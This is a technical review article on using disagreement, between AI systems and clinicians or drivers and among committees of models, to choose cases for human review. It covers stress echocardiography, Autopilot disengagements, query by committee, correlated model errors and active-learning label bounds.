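A stress echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart at rest and under exertion. If part of the heart wall moves abnormally under stress, a narrowed artery may be limiting its blood supply. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) compares cardiologists' readings of these scans with those of EchoGo Pro, an AI that rates the risk of severe coronary artery disease.

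The AI and the cardiologists agreed on 512 of 854 patients, or 60%. Of the other 342 scans, the AI rejected 222 for poor image quality and the cardiologists reached no conclusion on seven, so only 113 were disagreements. These make up 18% of the 625 scans that both could read. The cardiologists saw a problem in 77 of them and the AI in 36.

*The value of core lab stress echocardiography interpretations* (Kataoka, Scherrer-Crosbie and colleagues, 2015) provides a human baseline for comparison. It compared local doctors' readings of 81 stress echocardiograms with those of experts at a central laboratory. Both groups graded the shortage of blood to the heart as absent, mild, or moderate to severe, and they disagreed on 15 scans (19%). They agreed on 87% of the clearer scans and 75% of the poorer ones, but the sample was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

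EchoGo Pro only separates high risk from low, so a fairer comparison merges the lower two grades. Local doctors and the laboratory then disagreed on 11 of 81 scans, or about 14%, which is not far below the AI's 18%. But about half the scans in the laboratory study showed moderate or severe problems, whereas most of the AI's patients had normal scans. When most patients are healthy, two readers who usually report a normal scan will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.73 for the two groups of doctors and 0.30 for the AI and the cardiologists. Kappa also tends to fall when a condition is rare, so the difference in patients may account for some of the gap. To know how much, a hospital would need a benchmark from its own mix of patients.

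The AI and the cardiologists also answered slightly different questions. The AI looked for signs that an artery was at least 70% blocked, while the cardiologists looked for any abnormal movement under stress. They could disagree about a patient with a milder blockage and both be right.

Disagreements were more common in patients with existing health problems, as the published counts show.

| Condition | Disagreement in patients with it | Disagreement in patients without it |
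|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 71 of 325 (22%) | 42 of 300 (14%) |
| Diabetes | 31 of 121 (26%) | 82 of 504 (16%) |
| Existing coronary artery disease | 33 of 118 (28%) | 80 of 507 (16%) |

Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the AI sees only the images, while cardiologists also consider the patient's history. In a separate survey of 61 cardiologists, many gave the same explanation for disagreements with AI tools in general. This is plausible. Another possible explanation is that a disagreement requires at least one side to see a problem, which is more likely in a patient who already has heart disease. The study didn't establish who was right, so it can't separate the two explanations.

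Knowing the patient's history can also mislead doctors. The local doctor gave the more severe grade in 13 of the 15 disagreements in the laboratory study. The laboratory had only the images, and Kataoka and colleagues suspect that symptoms and other test results had influenced the local doctors.

*PROTEUS Study* (Woodward, Bajre and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial that supplied the data for the AI comparison. Clinicians in the trial received the AI's report to use while interpreting the scan, so the 18% may also be too low.

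### "Arguing Machines"

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2019), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was an early test of whether disagreement can predict trouble on the road. It compared two machines rather than a machine and a person. The first generation of Tesla's Autopilot steered the car, while a separate neural network worked out its own steering angle from video of the road. The study tried to predict disengagements, the moments when control passed from Autopilot back to the driver.

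The data covered 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 Teslas and included 6,500 disengagements. The researchers trained the network to reproduce the steering recorded while Autopilot kept the car in its lane, so it was largely learning to copy the system it would later check. They limited the frames from straight roads because too many would have taught the network to steer straight almost all the time.

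To measure disagreement, the researchers capped both steering angles at 10 degrees to either side and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. They added up the differences over one second of video (30 frames) and counted a total above a threshold as a disagreement. The best threshold was 10, equivalent to a difference of about 3.3 degrees lasting the whole second, or 10 degrees lasting a third of a second.

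The researchers marked a six-second period around each disengagement, from five seconds before the driver took over to one second after. They tested the threshold on one-second windows, half from these periods and half from the rest of the driving. The error rates for missed disengagements and false alarms averaged 9.6%, which gives the paper's headline accuracy of 90.4%.

The abstract describes this figure as the share of difficult disengagements that the method predicted, but it is the accuracy on a balanced set of windows. It may also be somewhat too high, because the driver is steering instead of Autopilot in the second after a takeover, and some of the correct answers may have come from detecting a takeover that had already happened.

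The researchers also installed the network in a Tesla, with a screen that warned the driver when the two systems disagreed. They reported that it gave useful warnings during a rush-hour demonstration, but they didn't measure how often it raised false alarms.

### What the warnings would be worth in ordinary driving

Half the test windows came from disengagement periods, but such periods are far less common on the road. At six seconds each, the 6,500 disengagements make up about 10.8 of the 420 hours, or 2.6%. Fridman and colleagues did not calculate how many warnings would be correct at that rate. The estimate below assumes that both error rates equal the 9.6% average.

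| | Near a disengagement | Other driving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driving | 10.8 hours | 409.2 hours | 420 hours |
| Flagged | 9.8 hours | 39.3 hours | 49.1 hours |
| Not flagged | 1.0 hours | 369.9 hours | 370.9 hours |

Reviewers would have about 49 hours of flagged driving to watch, and only one flagged second in five would be near a disengagement, compared with about nine in ten in the balanced test. The network and threshold are the same, so the difference comes from the base rate.

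The flags still help, since disengagement periods are nearly eight times as common in the flagged driving as in the full recording. But for half the flagged time to be near a disengagement, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.6% to about 2.4% without the network missing more disengagements.

A correctly predicted disengagement may not reveal a danger, because drivers also take over for ordinary reasons, such as leaving a highway. The researchers nevertheless treated every disengagement as a situation that a person handled better. Some of the false alarms may also have been moments when the driver should have taken over and didn't.

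Raw disagreements tell you much more when what reviewers are looking for is common. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026) covers X-rays of injured patients, and about half of its 1,143 cases had fractures. It reports 144 disagreements between software and radiologists who could consult it. In 94 of them (65%), one side missed a fracture that the other found. The radiologists missed 57 and the software missed 37. A hospital with a list like that could reasonably review every disagreement on it.

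### Mistakes that leave no disagreement

Fridman and colleagues also tested their idea on 50,000 photographs, using two neural networks that each named the object in a picture. The networks disagreed on 23.3% of the photographs, which included 57.6% of those the first network got wrong, counting only its top answer. On the other 42% of its errors, both networks gave the same wrong answer, perhaps partly because they had learned from the same pictures.

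Reviewing the disagreements cut the first network's error rate from 25.2% to 10.7%, while reviewing the same number of photographs at random cut it to 19.3%. But the researchers assumed that the human reviewer was always right. If the reviewer got one in ten of the disputed photographs wrong, the error rate would be about 13%.

Studies that check only disagreements can't detect shared mistakes. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms for detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) covers 3,902 head scans, which two radiologists and three AI systems checked for bleeding. The researchers reviewed the 385 scans that at least one of the five marked positive, and found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed. They did not review the 3,517 scans that all five called negative, so any scan with a bleed that all five missed counted as healthy.

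The fracture study may have a similar gap. It reports 68 errors by the software and 76 by the radiologists, which add up to exactly the number of disagreements. It therefore recorded no case in which both were wrong. That would be surprising among 959 injured patients, but it would happen if the researchers had treated every agreement as correct.

In the chest X-ray trial, researchers could count some shared mistakes because they knew which patients were later diagnosed with lung cancer. Radiologists had reported a normal X-ray for 86 of the 558 people with cancer. The software had flagged something in 53 of those cases, so they would appear on a list of disagreements. In the other 33, the software had found nothing either. Woznitza and colleagues report that those 33 patients had the longest delays, with a median of 177 days from X-ray to diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the radiologist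 and the software had found something abnormal.

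## Ranking disagreements with a committee of models

A large disagreement between an AI and a human may be harmless, so a team needs another way to decide which cases to review first. One option is to give each case to a committee, meaning several models trained for the same task, and see whether their answers differ. If they do, the models' training data probably didn't settle what to do, and a reviewer's answer is likely to improve them. A reviewer's answer will probably add little when the models agree, unless they are all wrong.

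### Where the idea came from

In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training several models on the same data and asking for the correct answer to cases that split the models evenly. One of their examples is a guessing game in which the learner looks for a hidden number and finds out only whether each guess is too high or too low.

As a simplified example, suppose a car should brake for any pedestrian closer than a certain distance, and its software has to learn that distance from examples. In those examples, braking is right at 10 meters and unnecessary at 30, so any threshold in between fits the data. One model might use 16 meters and another 24. Both would brake at 8 meters and neither would brake at 40, so asking a reviewer about those distances wastes time. At 20 meters they disagree, and the correct answer rules out half of the remaining thresholds. This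 provides one bit of information, the most a learner can expect from a yes-or-no answer.

*Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) analyzes a committee of two models. The program takes the next case from a stream of unlabeled ones and picks two models at random from all those that fit the labels so far. If the two agree, the program discards the case. If they differ, it asks for the correct label and rules out every model that contradicts it. It stops after a long run of cases without a disagreement. For some kinds of problem, the error rate falls exponentially with the number of labels.

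Freund and colleagues also showed that the most informative query isn't always the most useful one. Suppose the right braking distance differs between day and night. A learner could query only daytime cases, gain a full bit from every answer, and still learn nothing about driving at night. Query by committee avoids this because it takes cases as they arrive. Once the models nearly agree about daytime driving, they rarely disagree on daytime cases, and most of the remaining disagreements are about night driving. A team that instead takes the highest scores from a stored log loses this protection and may end up with thousands of nearly identical cases.

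Both papers assume that a fixed rule determines every answer and that the labels contain no mistakes. Human driving and medical diagnosis don't meet these conditions, since careful people often make different choices in the same situation. Picking at random from every neural network that fits the data is also impractical, so engineers usually train the same network several times from different random starting points. They call the resulting set of networks a deep ensemble.

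### Measuring a split

The simplest measure counts votes. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, used vote entropy, which is 0 when all the models choose the same answer and 1 when they divide as evenly as possible:

D = −(1 / log *m*) × Σ (*V* / *k*) log (*V* / *k*)

Here *k* is the number of models, *V* is the number that chose a given answer, and *m* is the smaller of the number of possible answers and the number of models. The sum runs over the answers. With four models and a yes-or-no question, a 4–0 vote scores 0, a 3–1 vote scores 0.81, and a 2–2 vote scores 1.

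Vote entropy ignores how confident each model is. Mutual information takes this into account. It starts from the entropy of a single yes-or-no prediction, which measures its uncertainty in bits:

*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when the probability *p* is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, showed that the expected value of a label can be computed by subtracting one entropy from another:

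Mutual information = *h*(average of the models' probabilities) − average of *h*(each model's probability)

The first term is the uncertainty of the committee as a whole, and the second is the uncertainty of the individual models. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the models. The table applies the formula to four models that estimate the probability that the car should brake.

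| The four probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |

The average prediction is 0.5 in every row, so it can't distinguish them. The first row might be a pedestrian waiting at the curb, in a situation where pedestrians in the training data stepped out about half the time. All four models have learned this, and another example would not change much. The second row might be a person carrying a mattress, which two models classify as a pedestrian and two as a parked object. At least two of the models are badly wrong, and more data could correct them. Ranking by mutual information puts the second case above the first, which helps keep inherently unpredictable cases from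 filling the queue.

The third row comes from Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's example of predicting coin flips. The models split 2–2, so vote entropy is at its maximum, but mutual information is almost 0 because all four models give probabilities near 0.5. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. Labeling this case could change the prediction, but even if the true probability is 0.55, predicting the less likely side only raises the error rate from 45% to 55%.

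A low score doesn't prove that the models have seen enough similar cases. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of neural networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that an ensemble never directly compares a new input with its training data. It flags an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to respond to it differently. If they have all learned nearly the same solution, they will agree closely even when they are wrong.

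### Adding the human's decision

It is better to record the human's decision separately from the models' votes and look at the combinations of the two, because counting the human as one more committee member hides some of the most important cases. If eight models agree and the human differs, the nine-way vote has an entropy of only 0.50, compared with 0.99 for a 5–4 split. A list sorted by entropy would therefore rank a driver who contradicted every model far below cases where the vote was nearly even.

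| Committee | Human | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| United | Agrees with the models | Everyone is right, or everyone makes the same mistake |
| United | Disagrees with the models | Human error, a mistake all the models share, information only the human had, or a harmless difference in style |
| Split | Agrees with the deployed software | An unfamiliar case that the software may have got right by luck |
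| Split | Disagrees with the deployed software | An unfamiliar case in which the software may well be wrong |

When the models in the committee disagree with each other but the driver agrees with the deployed software, an ordinary log shows no disagreement. Comparing the models' outputs can therefore reveal weaknesses that comparing the software with the driver misses, provided the car saved the data.

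Disagreements are hardest to interpret when every model on the committee disagrees with the human. Suppose the human is wrong on 2% of cases, and each of eight models is wrong on 1%. If the models' errors were independent, all eight would be wrong together about once in 10¹⁶ cases, and a team could safely assume that the human had made the mistake. But if all eight fail on the same 1% of cases, the human is right in about a third of the conflicts. Each model is 99% accurate either way, and the votes in any one conflict look the same, so the team can't tell from the committee which situation it is in.

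There is evidence that committees of models find human mistakes when their members agree. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used groups of language models to search for errors in human-labeled text datasets. The more confidently the models contradicted a label, the more likely the label was to be wrong, and larger groups found errors more reliably. But if every model has learned the same mistake, the group can be confident and still be wrong.

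*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) similarly treats disagreement between models as strong evidence that a case deserves review, but agreement as weak evidence of correctness, because the models share training data. It draws on a project that used several language models to translate software from one form to another. A second model, which the developers had tried only to save money, produced a different result for one piece of code and exposed a faulty translation that had passed the earlier checks.

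### NVIDIA's test on night images

*Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes an early large test at the chipmaker NVIDIA. The team wanted its driving software to detect pedestrians and cyclists better at night, but its training set of about 850,000 images contained few night images of them. The team used a committee of eight models to search 2 million unlabeled night images.

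For each position in an image, each model estimated the probability that an object of a given type was centered there. The team measured disagreement with mutual information and scored each image by its highest value. Averaging over the image would have favored crowded scenes, where many slightly uncertain objects can outweigh a single very uncertain one. The team then took the 19,000 highest-scoring images, alternating between people and bicycles. Human experts chose the same number by hand.

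The team trained new models on each selection together with the original data. It held back a tenth of the new images for testing and repeated the experiment with three different splits. The table shows the gain over the original model in average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects and penalizes false detections.

| Test images | Training images chosen by | People | Bicycles | Cars |
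|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selections combined | Committee | +3.28 | +5.94 | +1.07 |
| Both selections combined | Experts | +0.74 | +1.36 | +0.62 |
| Experts' selection only | Committee | +1.35 | +3.18 | +0.28 |
| Experts' selection only | Experts | +1.28 | +2.28 | +0.58 |

The paper's text puts the experts' gain for people on the combined test set at 1.1%, but its table gives 0.74. The committee's gain was therefore either three times or more than four times the experts' gain.

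The combined test set favors the committee because it contained images from both selections, so about half were the kind the committee had picked for training. The committee's selection still did better on bicycles and about equally well on people in the other test set, which favors the experts because it contained only images they had picked. Neither test set was a random sample of night driving, so the gain on an ordinary night is unclear.

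The committee may have done better partly because the images it selected were more varied. The experts often chose many frames from the same stretch of video, while the committee's selection included low-contrast images, partly hidden objects and unusual scenes. Using the committee also meant that nobody had to choose images by hand, and labeling took about the same time for both selections.

On the team's older test set, all the new models performed about as well as the original. Haussmann and colleagues took this as a sign that the older set didn't cover all real conditions. If they had used only that set, they would have concluded that neither selection helped.

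This test shows that a committee can find useful training images. It didn't compare software with drivers, and finding the few disagreements that reveal a danger is harder.

### Later results and cheaper substitutes

A committee of eight models needs roughly eight times as much computing as one model. A carmaker can reduce the amount of computing by running the committee only on data its cars have already saved, but then it can't use the committee to choose what the cars save.

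One substitute that takes less compute is to run a single network several times with random parts switched off each time, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. In another of NVIDIA's experiments, a model trained on images chosen this way scored 72.0, below the 73.4 for random selection. Choosing images with six separate models raised the score to 75.3. Plain entropy, which doesn't separate disagreement between models from uncertainty the models share, scored 75.2.

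More recent work also casts doubt on disagreement as the best criterion for ranking. *probly* (2026) compares many uncertainty methods by how quickly a model improves when each method chooses its training examples. Ensembles did well, and two methods that need only one model came close. But total uncertainty, which includes ambiguity as well as disagreement, consistently beat disagreement alone. This may be because ambiguous cases often lie near the boundary between two answers, where a label helps locate the boundary. The order of the methods also varied considerably between datasets.

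*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) tested several measures of disagreement and got the best results by considering only whether the models would choose different answers, which is close to counting votes. But both papers measured how fast overall accuracy improved, and a method can raise overall accuracy while missing rare dangers.

Rivera, Stratil and Lienkamp (2025), in *Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection*, used a single model instead of a committee and ran it on each scene and its mirror image. Lidar maps a scene by measuring distances with laser pulses. A detector should find the same number of objects in both versions, so they scored each scene by the difference between the two counts, divided by the larger count. Counts of 2 and 4 give a score of 0.5, while counts of 20 and 22 give 0.09.

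With half the labels, this method matched the accuracy that random selection reached with all of them. It did so by starting with the scenes that had the smallest nonzero inconsistencies. Starting with the largest was worse than random selection when the model had little training data, and no better later on. The published curves show the best of three runs for each setting, so the method may be less reliable than they suggest. The size of an inconsistency was a poor guide to which cases to take first, as was the size of a disagreement between an AI and a driver.

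Another substitute, from *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), uses two language models. One answers a question, and the other reads the answer without writing its own. The score is higher when the second model assigns a lower probability to the answer's words. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, this score identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

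For object detection, *Generative Verification* (2026) uses one model to propose objects and another to check them without access to the first model's confidence. This avoids a practical problem with ordinary committees, whose members draw boxes around objects as well as labeling them. Two models may both detect a cyclist but draw different boxes, and engineers have to decide how much that difference should count as disagreement.

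### Separately built systems fail together

Much of a committee's value depends on its members making different mistakes. Software engineers tested this assumption because some safety-critical systems ran several versions of a program and followed the majority. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other.

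Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases. The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases. They failed together on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of those cases.

About half of the faults affected more than one program, and in the early analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give a wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Some parts of the problem were evidently difficult for everyone. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others.

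Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tested 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents built on models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131.

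In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often a pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

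Part of this overlap probably comes from the questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture overlapped more, so the models' origins matter too. Accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so CAPA corrects for chance agreement, much as Cohen's kappa does:

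CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The similarity measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every possible answer. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

In a second experiment, nine language models graded other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher grades to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and grade. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A hospital that asked a language model to settle disagreements could therefore get a biased verdict if that model resembled the AI under test.

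Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models now well behind the best, and neither tested driving software or medical imaging. If the trend holds in those areas too, committees will become less useful for ranking as their members improve, because the models will disagree with each other on fewer cases and a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones they all make.

### Making a committee more varied

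The easiest way to create different committee members is to train the same network from different random starting points. But the members still share their design and data, so they may learn nearly the same solution. Training each member on a different part of the data adds some variety, but it doesn't help with situations missing from all the data, such as a type of vehicle the fleet has never encountered.

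Using models from different sources seems to help more. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 224 programming problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. Taking the majority answer from five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, this proportion fell below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt, so asking one model the same question in several ways is a poor substitute for a committee of different models.

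Adding a model with a different architecture may not make a committee much more varied. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggested this about Mamba, an alternative to the architecture most language models use. For cars, a committee can also include models that use different sensors. Lidar supplies its own light, so a lidar model can detect a pedestrian whom a camera model misses in the dark. But neither sensor can see through a parked van, and if the same people labeled the training data for both models, the two may also learn the same labeling mistakes.

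Weaker models added for variety will disagree with the others on easy cases, and reviewers will spend their time on those models' mistakes. It is therefore worth checking whether a new member adds useful disagreement.

Nogueira and colleagues use a formula that a team could apply to its own models. If one model fails on *F*₁ of *T* cases and another fails on *F*₂, both should fail on about *F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T* cases if their failures are independent. For example, models that fail on 50 and 40 of 1,000 cases should share about two failures. If they share 20, the second model adds much less than would be expected from its separate training. The team should choose the 1,000 cases at random, because a set of cases on which the committee disagreed would leave out the mistakes that all its members share.

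## Choosing which disagreements to label

Reviewers label a case by giving an answer about it, such as "the car should have braked." A committee's scores rank the cases, but they don't show how many of them need labels or how much the reviewers' mistakes matter. The theory of active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people label, answers both questions for simple problems.

### Skipping answers that follow from earlier ones

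In the earlier example, a car learns how close a pedestrian must be before it brakes. Suppose the right distance could be anything from 0 to 100 meters. If a reviewer says the car should brake for a pedestrian 50 meters away, it should also brake for one 20 meters away, so the reviewer doesn't need to label that case. The rules that still fit have thresholds from 50 to 100 meters, and they give different answers only for pedestrians in that range. This range is the disagreement region, the set of cases on which at least two of the remaining rules differ.

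The CAL algorithm, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who proposed it in 1994, requests labels only inside this region. Query by committee checks whether two randomly chosen rules differ on a case, while CAL in effect checks whether any of the rules that still fit differ on it.

If the team can ask about any distance, it can always pick the middle of the region, so that each answer halves it. Ten answers then shrink the region from 100 meters to 9.8 centimeters. If reviewers instead labeled pedestrians at random distances, they would need about 3,700 labels for a 95% chance of having one within 10 centimeters of the threshold on each side.

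CAL takes cases as they arrive, so it can't always select a case in the middle of the shrinking region. In this example it would need about 15 labels on average, but thousands of pedestrians would have to pass the car before enough of them fell inside that region. This trade-off suits silent running, where recording a case takes much less effort than reviewing it.

### When choosing saves little

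How much CAL saves depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks as the remaining rules improve. The usual measure, which appears in recent work such as *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026), is the disagreement coefficient, θ:

θ = the largest value, over all *r* > 0, of (share of cases in dispute among rules within *r* of the correct one) / *r*

A rule is within *r* of the correct one if the two differ on at most a share *r* of all cases. In the braking example, with pedestrians spread evenly over the 100 meters, the rules within 1% have thresholds up to 1 meter from the correct one on either side. These rules disagree over a stretch of 2 meters, or 2% of cases, so the ratio is 2. The ratio is also 2 for smaller values of *r* and never higher, so θ is 2.

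Hira, Kau and Sorrell (2024), in *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning*, describe a case in which choosing what to label doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a log contains 1,000 equally common situations, and for each one there is a candidate rule that gets only that situation wrong. Each rule is 99.9% accurate, but the rules disagree with one another somewhere on every situation in the log. The coefficient is 1,000, and eliminating all of these rules requires labeling every situation.

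Some dangerous faults resemble this. If software fails only behind one unusual type of trailer, correct answers about ordinary traffic don't help reviewers find the fault. Hanneke and Yang (2014) note in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that a small change to the braking problem can remove most of the benefit. Finding a threshold is easy, but finding an interval can take about as many labels as random selection. If the software fails only for pedestrians between 41 and 42 meters away, a correct answer at 60 meters barely narrows the search. Reviewers have to keep checking distances until they happen to hit the interval, after which they can find its edges quickly.

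A carmaker can't look up the coefficient for its own software. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper limit on the coefficient for decision trees, which classify cases through a series of simple tests. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) adapts CAL to neural networks but leaves a full analysis of the coefficient for these networks to future work.

### How A² copes with wrong labels

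CAL discards a rule as soon as it contradicts one label. If the correct threshold is 60 meters and a reviewer wrongly says that the car needn't brake at 50, CAL eliminates the correct threshold and asks every later question about distances below 50 meters.

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford's A² algorithm (2006) avoids this by waiting for statistical evidence. In each round, it collects labels for a random sample from the disagreement region and calculates a range for each rule's true error rate there. It discards a rule only if the bottom of its range is above the top of another rule's range.

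For example, suppose three rules contradict 12, 18 and 30 of 100 labels. The 95% ranges for their error rates are roughly 7–20%, 12–27% and 22–40%. A² drops the third rule, which is almost certainly worse than the first, but keeps the second. This process stops helping once the disagreement region is small compared with the best rule's error rate. A² then labels one last batch and picks the remaining rule with the fewest errors.

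Hira and colleagues give the following limits on the number of labels needed. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how the number grows but not its exact size.

| | Random labeling | Labeling in the disagreement region |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | (1/ε) log(*N*/δ) | θ log(1/ε) log(*N* log(1/ε)/δ) |
| Some wrong labels | (1/ε²) log(*N*/δ) | θ² log(1/θν) (ν²/ε² + 1) log(*N*/δ) |

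Here *N* is the number of candidate rules and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The target, ε, is the error rate the team will accept. When some labels are wrong, ε is instead how far the chosen rule's error rate may exceed the best rule's. The noise, ν, is the share of labels that even the best rule contradicts.

With correct labels, tightening the target error from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many random labels but only about one and a half times as many chosen ones. When some labels are wrong, the important term is ν²/ε², where ν is the noise rate and ε is the target error. With 10% noise, this term is 100 at a target of 1% and 400 at a target of 0.5%.

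The square comes from the labels inside the disagreement region. Suppose the remaining rules differ on only 10% of cases and most of the wrong labels fall there, so that labels in the region are not much better than coin flips. Two rules whose overall error rates differ by 1 percentage point differ by 10 points within the region. Detecting a 10-point difference with such noisy labels takes on the order of 1/0.1², or 100, labels. No algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case.

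Choosing which disagreements to label still helps. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, notes that A² never learns much more slowly than random labeling, but because its limit includes θ², for some problems nobody could prove it did better. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, settled the question with a new algorithm whose limit has no θ in its main term. That term is always smaller than the one for random labeling, by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate. With 10% noise, the best possible learner would therefore need very roughly a tenth as many labels, and the advantage shrinks as noise increases. The committees that engineers use in practice have no such guarantee.

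### Random and systematic mistakes by reviewers

Whether a team faces this worst case depends on the kind of mistakes its reviewers make. If the mistakes are random, the team can reduce them by having several people label each case and taking the majority answer. If each reviewer is wrong on 10% of cases, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% and a majority of five on 0.9%. At a target of 1%, the term (ν²/ε² + 1) falls from 101 to about 9 with three reviewers and to less than 2 with five. Counting every vote and ignoring the logarithms, the total falls from 101 to about 27 with three reviewers and about 9 with five.

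Some cases should get more votes than others. If the first three reviewers agree on a case, it needs no more labels, and more votes may never settle a case on which careful people split evenly. Hanneke and Yang designed an algorithm that requests repeated labels for the same case but stops early if the case is very noisy. They proved that, under a common noise assumption that limits how many cases are close to a coin flip, active learning always needs fewer labels than random labeling as the target error rate becomes small.

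*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the trained model decline to answer when the two possible labels are almost equally likely. The learner then needs exponentially fewer labels than one that must always answer, and it avoids selecting noisy examples to label. The approach is useful only if there is a safe fallback when the model declines, such as slowing down or calling a doctor.

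Repeated labeling doesn't help with systematic mistakes. For example, people watching video may all underestimate how fast a motorcycle is approaching at night. A hundred reviewers would then give the same wrong answer as one. If a candidate rule fits these wrong answers, the labels look clean and the model learns the mistake. Otherwise, the noise stays at 10% no matter how many people vote.

A team can get some idea of whether its labeling mistakes are random or systematic by having several people label the same cases. Differences between their labels reveal random mistakes, but agreement doesn't rule out systematic ones. Detecting those requires other evidence, such as a radar measurement of the motorcycle's speed.

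### When a learner should ask a human

Robotics researchers have studied how a machine that learns by imitating a person can decide when to ask for help. Unlike in silent running, their machines take control some of the time, but the rules for asking could also select which logged cases to label.

Much of this work builds on DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. A model that learns only from recordings of an expert has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger lets the model act, collects the expert's choice in every situation the model reaches, and retrains on the combined data. This requires many labels and is awkward for a human driver, who has to keep giving steering commands that mostly have no effect on the car.

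Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced SafeDAgger in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* to reduce the number of questions put to the expert. A second neural network predicts, without asking the expert, whether the model's steering would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). If it predicts a larger difference, the expert takes over and the system saves the case for training.

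Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator, on three tracks it hadn't trained on. With the second network deciding when to hand control to the expert, even the initial model drove without trouble. The expert had control 7% of the time without traffic and 11% with it. After three rounds of retraining, the model drove perfectly on its own, and it improved faster than one trained with ordinary DAgger on the same number of examples. However, the expert was a program with direct access to the positions of the other cars. It didn't make the mistakes a tired or inconsistent human would, so the results don't show how SafeDAgger would handle them.

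Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argue that a single limit on the difference between model and expert will be too strict far from danger and too loose close to it. They added a committee of networks and let the model act only if the networks' average action was close to the expert's and the networks agreed closely with each other. They reasoned that experts avoid danger, so situations missing from the experts' recordings are more likely to be dangerous.

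The tests used a simulated pendulum, which the model had to balance upright, and a simulated running robot. On the pendulum, the limit on difference alone let the model act in scattered situations where it matched the expert by chance. In the robot tests, the committee condition alone produced a better model for the same loss of safety, and using both conditions was better still. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, notes that the expert has to provide an action at every step. This burdens someone supervising a robot but adds no work in silent running.

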